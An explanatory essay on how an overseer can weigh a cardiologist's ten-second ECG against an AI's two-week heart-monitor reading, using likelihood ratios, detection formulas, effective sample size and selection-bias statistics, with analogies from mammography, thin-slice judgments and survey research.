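# Resolving conflicts between a brief expert inspection and an AI's extended observation

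## The conflict and the terms needed to describe it

AI systems now monitor patients, fields and industrial processes for weeks at a time, while human experts still inspect them only briefly. Sometimes the two reach opposite conclusions about the same case. A *brief inspection* is the expert's short, direct examination. An *extended observation* is the AI's reading of a record that covers a long period or a large area. The *overseer* is the person or body that must act when the expert and the AI disagree, usually without time to establish the truth first.

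### A heart monitor and a ten-second recording

A patient with occasional palpitations wears a heart monitor for 14 days. An AI reads the whole recording and reports atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart contract without coordination, making the pulse irregular. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe blood-thinning drugs for it. On the last day, with the monitor still in place, the patient sees a cardiologist, who takes a standard electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second trace of the heart's electrical activity. The ECG shows a normal rhythm, and the cardiologist writes to the patient's family doctor that the AI is wrong. The family doctor, who must decide whether to prescribe the drugs, is the overseer.

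Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) calls it paroxysmal when an episode ends within seven days, and most episodes that end by themselves last less than 48 hours. A patient can have an episode on Tuesday and a normal ECG on Friday. The cardiologist looked at only one of the 120,960 ten-second intervals in fourteen days.

In the mirror case, the ECG is still normal, but the cardiologist also notices that one of the monitor's electrodes has half peeled off the skin. Fibrillation shows on a trace as irregularly spaced heartbeats without the P wave, the small deflection that normally precedes each beat. Poor electrode contact adds noise that can hide the P waves and look like extra beats, so the loose electrode could explain the AI's finding even if the patient's heart is healthy. Besides the same ten seconds of normal rhythm,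 the cardiologist now has *private information*, a relevant fact that one judge has and the other lacks.

Aboulmaaty (2026), in *When the ECG Misleads*, describes a patient whose doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a portable monitor and treated it with catheter ablation, an invasive heart procedure. A careful second look at the original recording showed signal interference and no fibrillation. *Six-lead electrocardiography compared to single-lead electrocardiography and photoplethysmography* cites El-Sherif and colleagues, who found artifacts in 48 of 1,000 recordings from portable or hospital monitors. Readers had mistaken most of these artifacts for atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter, or a fast rhythm of the heart's lower chambers.

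The loose electrode doesn't settle the matter either. It may have come loose that morning, days after the episodes that the AI flagged.

### Four sources of conflict

The two cases look alike to the family doctor because in both the AI reports fibrillation and the cardiologist objects. But the objections are quite different, and it helps to ask where a disagreement comes from before deciding which side should prevail.

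Often the two judges have different data. The AI had two weeks of signal from a couple of electrodes, while the cardiologist had ten seconds from a fuller set and also had the patient in the room. The loose electrode is another example of this difference.

Two judges can also read the same data differently. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, compared an AI system with certified technicians on the same recordings from 14,606 patients, who wore monitors for 14 days on average. The technicians missed a critical rhythm disorder for the whole length of the recording in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients, the AI in 3.2. The AI paid for this with more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 days of recording against the technicians' 5. Both had every heartbeat in front of them. (The AI's manufacturer employed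 some of the study's authors, although the steering group met without its staff.)

In other disagreements, the judges are answering different questions. The cardiologist's ECG shows what the heart is doing now, while the AI's report covers what it did at any time in two weeks. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) provides a less obvious example from 854 ultrasound scans of hearts under stress. Cardiologists and AI agreed on 512 scans and conflicted on 113; the AI rejected most of the rest for poor image quality. But the cardiologists were judging whether part of the heart wall moved abnormally, while the AI was rating the risk that a coronary artery had narrowed by 70% or more. These conditions usually occur together, but either can occur alone, so some of the 113 conflicts may involve no mistake.

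Finally, the judges may apply different thresholds for raising an alarm. One threshold is how long an irregular rhythm must last to count as atrial fibrillation. For monitor recordings, it is usually 30 seconds, which the ESC describes as a consensus opinion with limited evidence behind it. A standard ECG lasts only ten seconds, and there fibrillation counts if it persists across the trace. If a monitor captures a single 20-second run, a program with a lower cut-off flags it, while a cardiologist who applies the 30-second rule reports no atrial fibrillation, even if both classify every beat the same way. Another threshold is how probable fibrillation must be before the program raises an alarm. A lower setting catches more true episodes but produces more false alarms, so a program with a low setting and a sceptical doctor can reach different conclusions from much the same reading of the evidence.

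Some of these conflicts are only apparent. In the original case, "this patient fibrillated at some point in the last two weeks" and "this patient's rhythm is normal now" can both be true. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood* likewise notes that, in screening, one ECG taken during normal rhythm may miss people who have the disorder. The cardiologist's conclusion that the AI is wrong follows only if fibrillation would have shown up in any ten-second sample. That is true for patients who fibrillate continuously, but not for those with paroxysmal fibrillation, which is what the AI reported.

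If electrode noise produced the AI's finding, the AI has no evidence of fibrillation, and rewording the question will not reconcile the two reports.

### Scoring the two judgments

Where a real conflict remains, the family doctor needs to know how accurate each source is. Measuring this requires a *reference standard*, the evidence that researchers treat as the truth when they score a judgment. Johnson and colleagues used 17 panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, who labelled 5,235 short strips of recording without seeing how the AI or the technicians had classified them. This standard is good but imperfect. If the AI and the technicians both missed a patient's arrhythmia, the panels could not find it either, so the scores of both may be somewhat too high.

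*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases a method detects, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases it correctly rules out. For atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds, the AI's sensitivity was 99.1% and its specificity was 96.9%. So it missed about 1 in 100 people who had the disorder and wrongly reported it in about 3 in 100 who did not.

In this study, 82.3% of the AI's reports of fibrillation were correct, not 99% or 97%. The figure is lower because it also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is among the people examined, before taking either judgment into account. The study's figures imply a base rate of about 13%. Since most patients did not have atrial fibrillation, even a small error rate among them produced a fair number of false reports.

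A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a finding if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the AI's report this is 99.1% divided by 3.1%, or about 32. A ratio of 1 means the finding carries no information about the claim, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the claim.

The cardiologist's normal ECG also has a likelihood ratio, which we can estimate from a large study of a similar case. In *Screening for atrial fibrillation using an ECG monitoring patch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 9,998 older people in rural China one standard ECG and then a patch to wear for up to seven days. An AI read the patch recordings, and cardiologists checked every case it flagged. The single ECG detected fibrillation in 16 of the 195 people with the paroxysmal form and missed it in the other 92%. If essentially everyone without the disorder also has an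 ECG that shows no fibrillation, the likelihood ratio of a normal ECG is about 0.92, very close to the value of 1 that would provide no information.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the way to combine these numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio**

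A base rate of 13% corresponds to odds of about 0.146. Multiplying by 32 for the AI's report gives 4.7, or a probability of 82%. This matches the share of correct reports in the study because the base rate was derived from that share. Multiplying again by 0.92 for the cardiologist's normal ten-second ECG gives 4.3, or 81%, which lowers the probability by about one percentage point.

The 13% starting point is too high for this patient because it includes people who fibrillate continuously, which a normal ECG all but rules out. Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that, among people with the same true condition, the ECG result does not depend on what the AI reported. This is only roughly true, because the ECG and the AI are both more likely to detect fibrillation in someone who has it for many hours.

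The base rate matters far more than the ECG. Zhou and colleagues found paroxysmal fibrillation in 1.9% of their participants. At that base rate, if the AI's likelihood ratio of 32 from the American patients still applies, fibrillation is less likely than not even after the same report.

The loose electrode changes the AI's likelihood ratio because it affects how often the AI would report fibrillation in a healthy patient. It is not itself evidence about the heart. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly attached electrode led to a false report in half of healthy patients instead of 3 in 100. The ratio would drop from 32 to about 2.

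| Situation | Before either judgment | After the AI's report | After the normal ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient sent for monitoring, electrodes sound | 13% | 82% | 81% |
| Older person in a screening programme, electrodes sound | 1.9% | 39% | 37% |
| Patient sent for monitoring, electrode loose (assumed figures) | 13% | 22% | 21% |

The cardiologist's observation about the electrode's adhesive gave a reason to doubt the AI's report, which ten seconds of normal heartbeat could not do. How much weight it deserves depends on facts the family doctor would have to look up. The AI that Johnson and colleagues tested includes a component that marks unreadable signal, and its 3% false-report rate already includes errors caused by ordinary poor contact. The observation therefore counts for a lot only if this electrode's contact was worse than usual while the AI was recording its episodes.

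*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. An AI that attached "82% confident" to each of its fibrillation reports would have been well calibrated among the patients Johnson and colleagues studied. The same label would be far too confident in the screening programme, where about 39% of reports would be correct on the arithmetic above. Older software also gave unqualified labels that were less reliable than they sounded. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 908 ECGs from Swedish primary care that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation; on re-assessment, 7% of the labels were wrong. People can be miscalibrated too. A cardiologist who writes "the AI is wrong" because of a normal ECG is expressing near-certainty in a conclusion that has a probability of about 19% for the patient in the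 table's top row.

### Who is right and who decides

The family doctor can use this arithmetic to judge from the evidence who is probably right, but not to settle who should make the final decision. That depends on authority, responsibility and the consequences of each kind of error. So a doctor may think the AI is probably right and still order another week of monitoring before prescribing, because the delay is short and the drugs can cause bleeding. A hospital may leave the diagnosis to the cardiologist even where the AI has the better record.

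*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It makes a related distinction between people who do a task with an AI and people who monitor that work and can intervene in it. In its hospital example, a radiologist reads the scans that the AI has flagged, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. One possible intervention is an *override*, a human decision that goes against the AI's output, but having the power to override the AI is not evidence that the override is correct.

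Cardiologists already assume that the decision is theirs. Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 British consultants, who treated AI output as advice and mostly responded to a contradiction by ordering more tests or seeking a second opinion. When they had found coronary disease and the AI had not, they said they would need to be 69% sure of their own diagnosis, on average, to take no further action. In the reverse situation, the average was 65%. Using a confidence threshold like this is sensible, but it works only if the confidence is calibrated. In the heart monitor case, a cardiologist following the same rule would keep investigating if their only evidence was a normal ECG.

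### Why the situation is spreading

The same mismatch now occurs in ordinary office work, because AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) work for hours or days before a person checks the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Some of their tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still step in often, with at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Checking is much quicker than the work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time before developers merged an agent-written code change into a project was about 20 minutes in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. This is elapsed time, so the reading itself may have taken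 a few minutes or not happened at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that adding agents does not add reviewers. A reviewer who objects after a quick look at several days of work is in much the same position as the cardiologist with the ten-second trace.

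## What a brief inspection can and cannot show

A ten-second ECG can only show fibrillation that happens during those ten seconds. How much a negative result counts against a two-week record therefore depends on how much of the time the patient fibrillates, and can be calculated with a short formula.

### The chance of catching something intermittent

Suppose the patient fibrillates for a fraction *q* of the time. An ECG at a random moment catches the fibrillation with probability *q* and misses it with probability 1 − *q*. If a doctor takes *k* ECGs at independent moments, the chance that they all miss is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

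**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^k**

A patient who fibrillates 2% of the time spends almost seven hours of a fortnight in the abnormal rhythm. One ECG finds this 2% of the time, and ten find it 18% of the time. For a 95% chance the doctor would need 149. (When *q* is small, dividing 3 by *q* gives the number needed for 95% quite closely.)

In practice, repeated inspections are rarely independent. A patient in normal rhythm at noon will almost certainly still be in normal rhythm a minute later, so a second ECG then mostly repeats the first. If all seven hours of abnormal rhythm fell on Tuesday night, ten ECGs on Friday morning would all miss them.

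Patients also differ, which makes repeated ECGs less effective even when they are well spaced. If one of ten patients fibrillates 20% of the time and the others for only a few minutes a year, the average *q* is still 2%. But ten such ECGs of each patient will probably find the first patient and almost certainly none of the others. They therefore detect about 9% of cases, rather than the 18% expected if every patient fibrillated 2% of the time. Taking 149 ECGs of each patient would barely help.

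### Three years of continuous recording

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Rhythm Monitoring Strategies in Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* (Diederichsen, Haugan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much short checks miss. The researchers followed 590 people who had risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation. Each had an implanted recorder that monitored the heart continuously for more than three years, which gave 659,758 days of data. Senior cardiologists confirmed new fibrillation that lasted six minutes or longer, and the researchers reconstructed when all 20,110 episodes began and ended. They then simulated a single ECG or one week of monitoring by sampling these histories at random, and counted how many of the people with fibrillation each check would have found.

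| Simulated check | Sensitivity | Share of clear results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-second ECG | 1.5% | 66% |
| 30-second ECGs twice a day for 14 days | 8.3% | 67% |
| 24 hours of continuous monitoring | 11% | 68% |
| 48 hours | 13% | 68% |
| 72 hours | 15% | 69% |
| 7 days | 21% | 70% |
| 30 days | 34% | 74% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because about a third of the participants had fibrillation at some point. A doctor who declared everyone healthy without testing them would also have been right about two-thirds of the time.

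The twice-daily ECGs are a good test of the formula. If a single recording succeeds 1.5% of the time, 28 independent recordings should succeed about 35% of the time. The twice-daily ECGs succeeded 8.3% of the time, roughly what six independent recordings would achieve, even though each lasted three times as long as a standard ECG.

Spreading the same amount of monitoring over several periods recovers some of the loss. Diederichsen and colleagues found that three separate 24-hour recordings detected more fibrillation than one 72-hour recording. *Detection of occult atrial fibrillation in patients with embolic stroke* reports an analysis by Ziegler and colleagues of 574 people with pacemakers or similar implants and known fibrillation. Monitoring for one day a month over a year detected fibrillation in 71.0% of them, while monitoring for 30 consecutive days detected it in 64.6%. A single day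 a year detected it in 31.3%. At that rate, twelve independent recordings would have detected it in about 99%. Recordings a month apart hardly overlap in what they capture, so most of the gap between 71.0% and 99% probably comes from differences between patients.

Spreading monitoring over separate periods doesn't always detect more cases. *Clinical Implications of Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Wearable Devices* cites a simulation of the year after a stroke of unknown cause, in which four separate weeks of monitoring detected 20.8% of cases and a single 30-day recording detected 22.8%.

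### What counts as a miss

The 1.5% is so low partly because Diederichsen and colleagues counted a person as a case if the implant recorded fibrillation at any time in more than three years. Someone whose first episode came in the thirtieth month therefore counts as missed by an ECG in the second month, when there was nothing to find. The cardiologist and the AI in the heart monitor case disagree about a much shorter period, the last two weeks. The 8% sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues found for one ECG fits that disagreement better, because their reference standard covered at most a week.

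The six-minute minimum has the opposite effect. It excludes brief runs that most short checks would miss, so the checks look somewhat better than they would under the usual 30-second rule. Mastbergen's *Optimizing screening for asymptomatic Afib* lists further limitations. The simulations assumed that every patient completed every check, which real patients don't, and the detection algorithm had a sensitivity of 95%, so some episodes never entered the data. NEJM Clinician adds that a manufacturer partly funded the parent trial. Correcting for all of this would not bring the 1.5% anywhere near the level at which a normal ECG would be good evidence of a healthy heart.

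Every simulated check was more sensitive in people aged 75 or over, in men, and in people who had episodes of at least 24 hours. A normal ECG is therefore stronger evidence against fibrillation in a patient whose episodes, if any, would be long.

### Seeing and failing to see

Suppose that, given the AI's report, the probability that a patient has fibrillation is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the cardiologist's ECG then comes back normal. Using the figure from Diederichsen and colleagues, a patient with the condition has a 98.5% chance of a normal trace. A patient without it is practically certain to have a trace without fibrillation. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.985, which lowers the odds to 8.87 and the probability to 89.9%. If the ECG instead detects the condition 8% of the time, the figure from Zhou and colleagues, the probability falls to 89.2%.

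For a normal result to lower a 90% probability to 50%, it needs a likelihood ratio of one ninth, so the check must catch the condition in at least eight of every nine people who have it. A single ECG meets that standard for continuous fibrillation but falls far short for paroxysmal fibrillation.

A more specific report from the AI gives the cardiologist more to test. If the AI reports that this patient fibrillated for 40% of the fortnight, and the pattern hasn't changed since, one normal ECG lowers the probability that the report is right from 90% to 84%. Ten normal ECGs at well-spaced times lower it to about 5%. An overseer can therefore learn more from a brief inspection by first asking the AI how much fibrillation it found, and when.

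A positive sighting is different, because one clear recording of fibrillation is enough to establish the AI's claim that the patient fibrillated at some time, however many normal traces surround it. If the original dispute were reversed, and the AI reported no fibrillation in two weeks of signal but the cardiologist's ten-second recording plainly showed it, the cardiologist's finding should usually prevail. A gap in the AI's coverage, or a rhythm that began after the monitor came off, would explain the conflict without any error by the cardiologist.

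But the sighting has to be trustworthy, which is a lot to require when the condition is rare. If an ECG shows fibrillation in 1.5% of the patients who have it, and readers mistake interference for fibrillation in 1% of healthy patients, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 and the sighting is nearly worthless. If they make that mistake in 1 in 10,000 healthy patients, the ratio is 150. Much of a sighting's practical value comes from the trace it leaves, which a second cardiologist can reread, whereas a failure to see fibrillation leaves nothing comparable to check.

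The form of the claim determines what a brief inspection can show. The cardiologist's short look can disprove a claim that something always happens, or prove that it sometimes does, but it is weak evidence that the thing never happens. Similarly, a single satellite pass that detects no methane over a gas field is weak evidence against occasional leaks recorded by ground sensors that have been running all month.

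Doctors have largely accepted that longer monitoring is better for detecting rare and unpredictable events. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* cites pooled randomised trials in patients with unexplained fainting, where implanted recorders led to a diagnosis in 46% of patients and conventional tests in 12%. This advantage comes from the length of the record, but it depends on the record being sound, because a fault that is present throughout does not average out.

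### Where a short look is enough

Some things are always present and visible to anyone who looks. For these, *q* is 1, so one look is enough to find them, and a longer record would not make their presence any more certain. For example, the cardiologist can see in a second or two that the half-peeled electrode is loose, although not when it came loose.

Psychologists have studied a less obvious stable feature, how people speak and move. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results on judgments made from less than five minutes of observed behaviour. In a typical experiment, untrained people watched or listened to short clips of someone, such as a therapist or a teacher, and rated that person. The researchers then compared the ratings with an outside criterion, such as a supervisor's evaluation or whether the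 person was lying.

The average correlation between judgment and criterion was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.48. Clips of under 30 seconds did about as well as clips of four or five minutes. The correlation for detecting lies was 0.31, and Ambady and Rosenthal note that accuracy in such studies rarely exceeds 65% when guessing would give 50%. They estimate that it would take 7,110 unpublished studies with null results to make the overall finding statistically insignificant.

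This evidence supports brief observation, but it transfers poorly to a single expert who contradicts an AI. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the criterion. The ratings were averages over groups, with a median of 37 judges per study, and averaging removes much of the error that any one judge makes. The comparison of clip lengths was mostly between studies with different tasks, and the longest clips were five minutes, so an overseer can't use it to estimate what another two weeks of observation would have added.

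Later work has qualified the finding on length. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* compared excerpts with the full five-minute videos they came from. One-minute excerpts predicted other measures somewhat less well than the whole video, but the first two minutes together did nearly as well for five of the six behaviours. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, reviewed such comparisons and concluded that researchers' choice of excerpt is often "an act of faith". Gaze and nodding are fairly consistent over an interaction, so a short excerpt represents them well. Speaking time varies more. Crossed arms may be too infrequent to appear in the excerpt at all, so the detection formula applies here as it does to heart rhythms.

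### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looks bad before they have found anything in it. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this on 49 specialists in four experiments. The radiologists saw each image for half a second before a blank outline replaced it. They rated how abnormal the image had looked and, in three of the experiments, marked the most likely location of the abnormality.

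The radiologists' ratings separated abnormal from normal images with a *d′* of about 1. This statistic is the difference between a judge's average ratings of the two kinds of image, divided by the spread of those ratings, and guessing would give 0. But the radiologists could not say where the abnormality was. When they saw both breasts of the same woman, 21% of their marks landed in the right region, compared with 18% expected by chance. Their ratings were still better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. Evans and colleagues infer that the radiologists were responding to a texture spread through the tissue, mostly in its fine detail. The skill is learned, since non-experts in an earlier experiment performed at chance.

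One of the researchers told WBUR (2016) that the radiologists were about 75% correct, and added that nobody should ever screen for cancer this way. With a *d′* of 1, a judge who favours neither answer is right about 69% of the time on both cancers and healthy breasts, so a bad impression is about 2.2 times as likely for a cancer as for a healthy breast. Half of the cases in the experiments were abnormal, but in real screening, where Evans and colleagues put the prevalence at about 0.3%, fewer than one in a hundred bad impressions would be a cancer.

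The most useful follow-up for an overseer is *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included two of the original researchers. The team showed 39 readers the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. Overall accuracy barely changed, with a 73% chance that a reader rated a random cancer above a random normal image in the first round and 72% in the second. But readers often rated the same image differently the second time. Only 13 of the 39 met the usual minimum standard for self-agreement, and agreement between readers was worse. When the team averaged each image's ratings across readers, the two rounds agreed almost perfectly. So the images contain a signal, but a reader's single glance detects it unreliably.

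The set held 40 cancers, 40 normal images, and 80 earlier images of women whose cancers were found at a later screening. The 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal included, on average, 11 cancers and 2 normal images, a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. The 20 rated least abnormal included 5 cancers and 4 normal images. A highly abnormal rating was therefore evidence of cancer, but a reassuring rating was not evidence of health. The asymmetry resembles the one for heart rhythms but has a different cause. Here the reader was shown the whole image, and the limit was how much a person can see in half a second. These cancers were also harder to detect than average, because one of the two radiologists who originally screened each woman had missed hers.

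Quick impressions may even pick up something that a careful search for tumours misses. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, found that removing some of the coarse detail improved radiologists' rapid judgments of mammograms from women who developed cancer two to three years later. The improvement appeared at two of the four filter settings, and the other two lowered overall performance, so the result needs replication. In the data from Gandomkar and colleagues, impressions of early images with no visible sign of cancer were only slightly better than chance.

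### When an expert's quick judgment deserves trust

An overseer usually can't run an experiment on the expert who has just objected, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a test that requires only some knowledge of the expert's working life. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses with excellent intuitions. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

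"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what is true or about to happen. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any reliable public cue would already have moved the price.

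Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected those he had picked out.

The conditions apply to tasks, so one person may meet them for one task and fail them for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Recognising fibrillation on a trace has valid cues, and a cardiologist has had thousands of chances to learn it. Noticing that a recording looks wrong, as with the loose electrode, is similar, and Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to spot an anomaly as a mark of genuine expertise. But a cardiologist is poorly placed to judge from a normal trace that a patient has had no episodes in two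 weeks. The trace contains little evidence about this, and the feedback is poor because patients who go home with a normal ECG seldom return with a complete record of their heart rhythm since then.

The cardiologist's confidence won't separate these cases. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that distinguishes sound intuitions from faulty ones. People's confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so weak, repetitive evidence tends to make them overconfident. Ten seconds of normal rhythm can have this effect because it contains only about a dozen heartbeats, all much alike.

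## How a long record can mislead

The heart monitor records 120,960 ten-second readings in a fortnight, and the cardiologist has one, but the AI doesn't have 120,960 times as much evidence because neighbouring readings largely repeat each other. Missing readings may not be missing at random, and every extra day brings another chance of a false alarm. The AI may also have interpreted the whole record using an assumption that was false from the start or became false later.

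### Readings that repeat each other

Statisticians express the real weight of a data set as its *effective sample size*, the number of independent, unbiased observations that would be as informative. Let *r* be the correlation between one reading and the next. It is 0 if the first reading is no guide to the second, and 1 if the first predicts the second perfectly. Often the correlation fades with distance, to *r*² between readings two steps apart, *r*³ at three steps, and so on. In that case *n* readings estimate an average about as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones:

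**effective sample size ≈ n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)**

With a correlation of *r* = 0.99 between consecutive readings, 10,000 readings are worth about 50 independent ones. Reading more often over the same period doesn't help, because consecutive readings become more correlated. Doubling the number of readings would raise *r* to about 0.995, and all 20,000 would still be worth about 50.

Suppose the patient fibrillates 2% of the time, in episodes that last an hour on average. Successive ten-second readings then have a correlation of about 0.997, and the fortnight of readings provides about as much information as 170 ECGs taken at independent moments. If the episodes last a day on average, the readings provide about as much information as seven.

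These figures apply to questions about the patient's usual condition, such as how much of a normal month they spend in fibrillation. Repetition is not a problem if the question is whether the patient fibrillated during these two weeks, because the monitor ran throughout.

An AI's mistakes also repeat, and they may not fade with time. *Programming Optimization in Implantable Cardiac Monitors to Reduce False-Positive Arrhythmia Alerts* covers eight patients whose implanted monitors had each sent more than ten false alerts in a month. The researchers traced the alerts to how each patient's heartbeat interacted with the device's settings. In two patients, extra beats from the upper chambers or an irregular but normal rhythm kept setting off false reports of atrial fibrillation, and stricter settings reduced them. If errors have the same correlation *c* however far apart they are, the effective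 sample size cannot exceed 1/*c*. At a *c* of 0.1, ten years of readings count for no more than ten independent ones.

The likelihood ratio of about 32 describes the AI's verdict on a patient's entire recording. If the AI reports 200 episodes, it would be a serious mistake for the family doctor to multiply by the ratio again for each one, as if they were 200 separate pieces of evidence. If all 200 episodes look alike and began in the hour when the electrode came loose, the last 199 add almost nothing to the first.

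### Readings that are missing for a reason

A long record also misleads if the moments it leaves out differ from the ones it contains. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. Take a whole population, which could be every voter in a country or every ten-second interval in a fortnight, and suppose the data cover only part of it. The average in the data differs from the true average by:

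**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between an item's value and whether the data include it. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if the value has no connection with the chance of inclusion.
- *f* is the fraction of the population that the data cover. The middle term shrinks to zero as *f* approaches 1, since a complete record leaves nothing out.
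- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the values, or how much they vary. If every item were the same, a single one would give the right average.

The formula follows from algebra and requires only that the recorded values be correct. The error equals the covariance between value and inclusion, divided by *f*, and writing the covariance in terms of ρ gives the three factors.

Setting the squared error equal to that of a simple random sample gives the effective sample size:

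**effective sample size ≈ [f / (1 − f)] / ρ²**

This approximation includes the fraction covered but not the number of observations. *Missing data as data* uses the same expression for self-reported PCR test results.

Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large survey he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were slightly less likely than others to have their preference recorded. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answered a survey with the same ρ, *f*/(1 − *f*) would be 1/99 and ρ² would be 0.000025, so the effective sample size would be about 400. A conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the actual error in an even race would be about 2.5 points.

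A correlation of 0.005 is about 76 times as large as random sampling from a population of that size would typically produce, even though it looks negligible. This is why 400 randomly chosen people can do as well as millions of volunteers.

Researchers can rarely check large surveys against something close to the truth. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) could, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses of the COVID-19 vaccine. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, they compared three surveys with those counts.

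| Survey | Typical size | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and essentially never contained it. Its effective sample size in April was below 10. The survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its weighting didn't correct for education. Bradley and colleagues think this explains only some of the error.

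Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but argue that this is the wrong way to judge it. They built it to detect changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county, and a steady bias cancels out when one week's figure is subtracted from the next. They also object that Meng's framework leaves out measurement error, so ρ no longer measures selection alone if people misreport their vaccination.

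Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) tested the argument about change in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. In the United States, the survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the level of vaccination and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. In India, where the survey collected about 25,000 responses a week and 84% of respondents were men, the figures were 2 and 1,922.

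This largely supports the designers on short-term change, but the bias wasn't completely steady. The median error in the American weekly change was 0.7 percentage points, and over the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied, errors of that size add up to about 10 points. A record can therefore be a good guide to the change since last week but a poor guide to the level, or to the change since winter.

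The same formulas apply to the heart monitor. Suppose the patient fibrillates 2% of the time, often during exercise, when sweat and movement spoil the signal. The monitor gets a readable signal in 80% of all ten-second intervals, but in only half of those with fibrillation, so the record shows fibrillation 1.25% of the time. Here ρ is about −0.107, and the 96,768 readable intervals are about as informative as 350 random ones. Another two weeks under the same conditions would double the number of readings but leave *f* and ρ unchanged, so the record would still show 1.25%.

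In this example the AI can still tell that the patient fibrillates, because it saw half of the abnormal time. If exercise spoiled the signal in every episode, the AI would report two weeks of normal rhythm, and a longer recording would only make that report look more convincing.

Meng points out that nobody can calculate ρ from the record alone, because the record contains only the items that were recorded. The overseer needs outside information, such as when the gaps occurred and what the patient was doing at the time. A brief inspection can supply some of this, since the cardiologist can simply ask whether the patient takes the monitor off to swim. A small set of readings taken at random times would be even more useful, because the overseer could combine it with the long record to correct the estimate.

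### More days, more false alarms

Even a record without gaps produces false alarms, and longer records produce more of them. DeepRhythmAI, the system that Johnson and colleagues tested, is a good example because its advantage was also greatest on long recordings.

The expert panels labelled 34-second strips. A program had cut these from randomly chosen recordings in which the AI or the technicians had reported a rhythm disorder. Overall, the technicians were about 14 times as likely as the AI to miss a critical disorder. The ratio was about 8 in recordings of one or two days and about 18 in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest time pressure, information overload and the technicians' weaker software as possible reasons.

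The AI's weakness was its false alarms. It raised 12 per 1,000 days, or about one for every six 14-day recordings. If the alarms fall at random, about 15% of patients get at least one.

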